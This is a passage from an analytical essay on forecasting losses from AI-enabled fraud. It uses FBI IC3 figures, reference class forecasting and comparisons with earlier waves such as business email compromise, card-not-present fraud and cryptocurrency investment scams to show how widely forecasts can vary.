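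A percentage increase also doesn't show how small the starting number was. Suppose a group of call centres takes 10 million calls a year, and deepfake attempts rise from 5 to 70. That is a 1,300% rise, but it adds only 65 attempts, and the total is still fewer than one call in 100,000. If conventional impersonation attempts doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 over the same year, they would grow by only 100% but add 77 times as many attacks. The deepfake growth rate can't be extrapolated for long, because within six years deepfake attempts would exceed the total number of calls.

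### When nearly all fraud uses AI

AI-enabled fraud will grow quickly as offenders adopt the tools, then slow to the growth rate of total fraud. If total fraud grows 10% a year, and the share that uses AI rises from 20% to 90% in four years and to 98% in the next four, AI-enabled fraud grows 60% a year in the first period ((4.5 × 1.1^4)^(1/4) − 1) and 12% a year in the second. A chart of AI-enabled fraud would show a surge and then a sharp slowdown, even though total fraud grew at a constant rate.

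This may already be happening in some areas. Mengesha and colleagues assume that AI use is "effectively ubiquitous" in sophisticated attacks on the financial sector. Under that assumption, a count of AI-enabled attacks there is the same as a count of sophisticated attacks. If every worker in a scam compound uses a chatbot to polish messages, a count of the compound's AI-enabled scams would likewise include all its scams.

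Once AI is as ordinary as computers are now, fraud victims may stop mentioning it in complaints, just as they rarely mention that an offender used a computer. The number of complaints that IC3 tags as involving AI could then fall even as the true share of fraud involving AI approached 100%.

A more useful category would record what AI did, because a scam in which software holds the whole conversation has very different costs from one in which a worker uses ChatGPT to correct spelling. Victims usually can't tell these apart, so investigators would have to get the information from seized devices and arrested offenders.

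## Whether earlier fraud waves are a fair comparison

Until investigators collect such records, a forecast of AI-enabled fraud has to take its growth rate from other frauds. Psychologists and planners have studied how to make this kind of comparison well since the 1970s. Their method, reference class forecasting, has known weaknesses that matter a great deal here.

### How the method works

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes information about a particular case from information about similar cases. An editor predicting a novel's sales, for example, knows its plot and author, and also something about how novels in general sell. People rely on what they know about the particular case, even when that is little, and neglect the general record. The paper proposes a five-step correction.

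1. Choose a reference class, such as recent novels of the same type.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Suppose these novels sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case. Suppose the editor loves the book and expects 12,000.
4. Judge how well anyone can predict such outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. An editor who can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
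5. Pull the estimate towards the average by that amount: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If an editor's guesses had no predictive value, the editor would score 0, and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky offered the steps as suggestions, and nobody had yet evaluated them systematically.

A later version for business readers contains an error. *The outside view* quotes a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman in which a film executive predicts $95 million in ticket sales, similar films average $40 million, and the predictability score is 0.6. The article's calculation gives $62 million, while the 1977 formula gives $73 million. Under the 2003 calculation, an executive who could predict sales perfectly would have to ignore the prediction and use the average.

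Kahneman's experience shows why the method appeals to people. He once joined a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method's first practical use, in transport planning. On average, rail projects had cost 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more, so a planner could correct a new budget without guessing what would go wrong. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

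Flyvbjerg had many finished projects to draw on, but a fraud forecaster has only three earlier waves. If a new case comes from the same pool as n past cases, it is as likely as any of them to be the highest or the lowest, so the chance that it falls outside their range is 2 ÷ (n + 1). With three waves, that chance is 50%. Forecasters tend to forget this. Kahneman and Tversky reported that the truth typically falls outside people's 98% confidence ranges more than a quarter of the time.

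### A case that belongs to many classes

The main objection to the method is that every case belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major account of what probability is, including accounts that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't escape the problem by relying on judgement instead.

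Kahneman and Tversky knew that a forecaster would usually have to choose among several reference classes. A new novel could be compared with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels generally. A broad class gives better statistics but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one may contain nothing like the new book. Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a chemical plant is closer to the problem of forecasting AI-enabled fraud. A manager planning an olefin plant that uses a new process might learn more from other chemical plants with new processes than from existing olefin plants, because the newness of the technology may matter more than the product.

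AI-enabled fraud could be grouped with other frauds or with other new tools that criminals adopted. Even among frauds, forecasters could choose waves that grew at very different rates, and the method would allow either choice. A bank that opposes new rules could choose card-not-present fraud in Britain after 2021, which hardly grew, while a company selling deepfake detection could choose cryptocurrency investment scams, which grew quickly.

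Fraud waves are sometimes easier to compare using a different measure. Kahneman and Tversky noted that unlike projects are easier to compare by the percentage they went over budget than by their cost. Growth multiples similarly make it easier to compare frauds of different sizes or in different currencies. A fraud rate would be better still, but nobody has a suitable total to divide AI-enabled fraud by.

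A forecaster can also adjust the result because the new case seems special. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can bring back the bias that the method removed, and so need strong evidence. Gressel and colleagues' week-long chats provide some evidence that AI software can win people's trust. There is much less evidence that this speeds up the growth of total losses, which the forecast is meant to predict.

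The method's supporters admit other limits. Flyvbjerg accepts that it may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes getting valid data on past cases as the hardest and slowest part. *Reference class forecasting*, a critical review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, says that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

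Kahneman and Tversky argued that a forecaster with imperfect foresight can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations the wrong predictions do more harm than the correct ones do good. This is a good reason not to make an explosion of AI-enabled fraud the central forecast. It is a weaker reason for a bank to ignore the possibility, since preparing for a surge that never comes may cost much less than being unprepared for one that does.

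The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends naming the specific method instead of saying "outside view," because people now use the phrase for so many things. This advice applies to fraud forecasts too. Extending IC3's total at its recent rate is trend extrapolation, and a panel's median is a survey of opinion. Neither is a reference class forecast, so the track record of reference class forecasting with railways doesn't support either one.

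### How the earlier frauds compare

The entries below simplify the histories in the earlier sections, and the last row is a judgement.

| | Business email compromise (BEC) | Card-not-present fraud | Robocall scams | AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step that became cheaper | Persuasion | Using stolen card details | Contact | Contact and persuasion |
| Who usually bore the loss | The firm that paid | Banks and shops | The person called | The victim |
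| A major response by defenders | Recovery team in 2018, eight years after the first complaints | Compulsory online checks in Britain in 2022, four years after losses peaked | Caller authentication in 2021, two years after calls peaked | US ruling on AI voices in 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release |
| Where the loss figures come from | Complaints to IC3 | Banks' own records | Reports to the FTC | Complaints to IC3 that mention AI |
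| Did the tool keep improving? | A little | A little | A little | Yes, repeatedly |

Business email compromise (BEC) is the closest match to AI-enabled fraud. In both, offenders gained a better way to persuade, victims have to bear the losses, and the figures depend on what victims choose to report. A forecaster limited to one comparison should probably use BEC, which grew very fast for about four years and then slowed sharply.

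However, no earlier wave has an equivalent of the last row. Fake invoices worked much the same way in 2019 as in 2015, and by 2019 many firms had learned to check them. If AI tools improve faster than people learn, growth might not slow in the same way. Heiding and colleagues' phishing tests support this, since AI emails caught up with those written by experts within a year. The British evaluation of 14 models supports it less, because newer models were not consistently more useful to a fraudster.

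The row on who bore the loss also suggests slower defences against AI-enabled fraud. Banks paid for much of the card fraud and could redesign card payments, and firms that lost money to BEC could start phoning suppliers. Someone who has sent savings to a fake investment site can't change how banks or websites work. Britain has given its banks a reason to act by making them refund victims of many scams, but most countries haven't.

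The difference in the row on loss figures affects the multiples. Growth in British CNP losses is close to growth in the money stolen, because banks record their own refunds. Growth in BEC losses also includes any change in how often firms complained to the FBI, so the two multiples are not directly comparable.

### Frauds that never became waves

The three waves are also a biased sample, because people remember the frauds that grew. IC3 received BEC complaints from 2010, but its annual series begins in 2014, after the method had spread. Frauds that died out often left no data series.

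Suppose 20 new fraud methods each take $10 million in their first year. Four years later, three of them take $100 million each and the other 17 still take $10 million each. If an agency gives a method its own category only above $50 million, only the three that grew tenfold will have their own categories. The average growth for all 20 methods is 2.35-fold (470 ÷ 200).

Real agencies are less strict than that. The FBI added a category for charity fraud in 2025, although its losses of $7.9 million were the smallest of any crime type. It also still counts SIM swaps, in which an offender gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another handset, even though reported losses from them fell 64%, from $48.8 million in 2023 to $17.4 million in 2025. The bias therefore comes partly from forecasters, who could include SIM swaps in the comparison but leave them out.

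One way to reduce the bias is to use every crime type in the FBI's three-year comparison, which gives losses in both 2023 and 2025 for 25 types.

| Change in losses, 2023 to 2025 | Crime types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 6 | SIM swap, ransomware, overpayment |
| Grew less than 1.5-fold | 4 | BEC, romance |
| Grew 1.5-fold to 2-fold | 6 | Investment, real estate |
| Grew 2-fold to 4-fold | 6 | Technical support, government impersonation |
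| Grew more than 4-fold | 3 | Employment, phishing, malware |

The median crime type grew 1.64-fold in two years, and the middle half grew 1.03-fold to 2.13-fold. The extremes come mostly from small categories. For example, malware losses rose 16-fold from only $1.2 million. The rise in phishing may partly reflect changes in how IC3 sorts complaints.

A forecaster can apply the five steps properly to this class. Suppose the forecaster expects AI-tagged losses to quadruple in two years, and can correctly say which of two frauds will grow faster 65% of the time, a score of 0.3. Malware distorts the class average, so the correction uses the median, 1.64. The corrected forecast is 1.64 + 0.3 × (4 − 1.64), or about 2.3-fold growth.

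The class still has flaws. Some of the 25 types, such as harassment, aren't frauds. The types all cover the same two years, so anything that changed reporting in general would have affected every type, and they amount to far fewer than 25 independent cases.

### The case that most favours fast growth

The usual list of earlier waves leaves out cryptocurrency investment scams. IC3 has a longer series for investment fraud as a whole, and 84% of investment fraud losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. The 2021 figure below is calculated from the 127% rise the FBI reported for 2022 (3.31 ÷ 2.27).

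| Year | Investment fraud losses | Growth | Complaints | Losses per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.34 billion | | | |
| 2021 | about $1.46 billion | 334% | | |
| 2022 | $3.31 billion | 127% | | |
| 2023 | $4.57 billion | 38% | 39,570 | $115,500 |
| 2024 | $6.57 billion | 44% | 47,919 | $137,100 |
| 2025 | $8.65 billion | 32% | 72,984 | $118,500 |

Losses grew 26-fold in five years. BEC grew about sevenfold in its best five years since 2015.

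Forced labour in the Southeast Asian scam compounds lowered the cost of long conversations with victims at about the same time as cryptocurrency let offenders take payments that banks can't reverse. BEC offenders made little use of cryptocurrency, which was involved in under 3% of their 2025 takings.

This comparison supports the case for fast growth more strongly than any of the three usual waves. It shows that losses can rise tenfold in two years when it becomes easier to talk to victims and collect money from them. AI could make talking to victims cheaper again, for offenders who have no scam compound, and the means of collecting the money already exist.

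Nearly all of the rapid growth came before ChatGPT, perhaps because scam compounds had already removed most of the labour shortage. Growth has been slower since scam workers started using chatbots.

The 2025 figures are slight evidence of a change. Complaints rose 52% while the average loss fell 14%, which could mean that scammers are pursuing less promising targets because conversation costs them less. It could also mean that more people with smaller losses are reporting them. Investment losses among people aged 60 and over nearly doubled, from $1.83 billion to $3.52 billion, while everyone else's rose only 8%. Some of that contrast may come from more people giving their age, which IC3 doesn't require.

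Defenders took several years to respond. In January 2024 the FBI and the Secret Service began Operation Level Up, which finds people caught in these scams and warns them. Agents notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved $226 million that year, about 3% of what victims of cryptocurrency investment scams reported losing. A new strike force is pursuing the compounds' leaders and seizing the American internet infrastructure they use, but it is too new for any effect to be visible in the reported losses.

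### A new wave or a tool for every fraud

Business email compromise is a type of fraud, card-not-present fraud is a way of misusing a payment system, and robocalls are a way of reaching people. AI most resembles the robocall, because it is a tool that an offender can add to almost any scheme. The FBI treats AI as a descriptor rather than a crime type, and AI-tagged complaints appeared in all 26 crime types in 2025.

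The other widespread descriptor, cryptocurrency, also appeared in all 26. It is a useful comparison because it has been spreading for longer, and unevenly. It featured in 84% of investment losses, 57% of technical-support losses and under 3% of BEC losses. Offenders adopted it where collecting the money had been difficult and where they could persuade victims to buy it. It is rare in BEC because a firm's accounts clerk won't pay a supplier in cryptocurrency.

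Cryptocurrency's share of reported losses may have stopped rising. Complaints that mention it accounted for $11.37 billion in 2025, up 22%, while all losses rose 26%, so its share fell from about 56% to 54%. A single year proves little, but this is what one would expect of a tool near saturation.

If AI follows the same course as cryptocurrency, comparing it with earlier fraud waves is misleading, because the early growth in AI-tagged losses would mostly reflect AI's rising share of fraud. If AI's share of 2025 losses had matched cryptocurrency's 54%, AI-tagged losses would have been about $11.3 billion, nearly 13 times the actual figure, even though victims' total losses were the same.

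AI could arguably still be treated as a wave. Some frauds, such as the fake video meeting that cost Arup $25 million, could hardly exist without it, and software that runs a whole scam might create more of them. But so far there are too few of these cases to estimate a growth rate for them. It seems better to forecast each existing type of fraud separately, then consider how AI might change it. Deloitte's 2024 forecast had that structure, though the firm didn't publish the details.

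### A worked forecast

The calculation below illustrates how much the choice of comparison matters and is not a prediction. It assumes that the $893 million of AI-tagged losses in 2025 grows exactly as an earlier fraud did over two and four years. For example, BEC losses rose 6.4-fold, from $275 million in 2015 to $1,770 million in 2019, and the same growth would bring AI-tagged losses to about $5.7 billion in 2029.

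| Comparison and starting year | Two-year growth | AI-tagged losses in 2027 | Four-year growth | AI-tagged losses in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC, 2015 | 2.5-fold | $2.2 billion | 6.4-fold | $5.7 billion |
| BEC, 2021 | 1.2-fold | $1.1 billion | 1.3-fold | $1.1 billion |
| British CNP fraud, 2004 | 1.4-fold | $1.3 billion | 2.2-fold | $1.9 billion |
| British CNP fraud, 2021 | 0.9-fold | $0.8 billion | 1.0-fold | $0.9 billion |
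| US phone fraud, 2020 | 1.8-fold | $1.6 billion | 2.2-fold | $1.9 billion |
| US phone fraud, 2021 | 1.2-fold | $1.1 billion | 1.6-fold | $1.4 billion |
| Investment fraud, 2020 | 9.9-fold | $8.8 billion | 19.6-fold | $17.5 billion |
| Investment fraud, 2021 | 3.1-fold | $2.8 billion | 5.9-fold | $5.3 billion |

The forecasts for 2029 range from $0.9 billion to $17.5 billion, a 19-fold difference. Moving the start of the investment series by one year cuts its forecast from $17.5 billion to $5.3 billion. Nobody knows which year of an earlier wave corresponds to 2025 for AI, and the first count of AI-tagged complaints isn't enough to determine it.

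Comparing the results with forecasts of total losses rules out little. The expert panel's medians for 2028 and 2031 imply total reported losses in 2029 of about $38 billion if AI progress is slow and $56 billion if it is rapid. Even $17.5 billion would be less than half of either total.

Reporting could widen the range further. AI-tagged losses are

T = A × r × m

where A is actual losses to AI-enabled fraud, r is the share of them that victims report, and m is the share of reported losses in which the complaint mentions AI. Suppose actual losses grow 2.2-fold by 2029, as CNP losses did from 2004. If r and m stay the same, tagged losses reach $1.9 billion. If r rises from 10% to 12%, they reach $2.3 billion. If publicity doubles m, they reach $3.9 billion, and if AI becomes too ordinary to mention and m halves, they reach only $1.0 billion. Halving or doubling m for every row stretches the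 range for 2029 to between about $0.5 billion and $35 billion.

The historical multiples also include changes in reporting. If firms became 50% more likely to report BEC between 2015 and 2019, the 6.4-fold rise in reported losses reflects a 4.3-fold rise in actual losses (6.4 ÷ 1.5). The forecast of $5.7 billion then depends on reporting of AI-enabled fraud improving by the same amount.

None of these figures measures uplift. If offenders would have stolen 90% of the $5.7 billion without AI, the uplift is about $0.6 billion, and if they would have stolen 40%, it is $3.4 billion. The growth of earlier frauds gives no evidence about which share is closer to the truth.

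AI could also add to losses that are never tagged as AI-related. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected reported losses in 2028 to be $15 billion higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That gap is larger than all but one of the sixteen forecasts of AI-tagged losses in the table. If the experts are roughly right, much of AI's effect will probably be in losses reported by victims who never mention AI.
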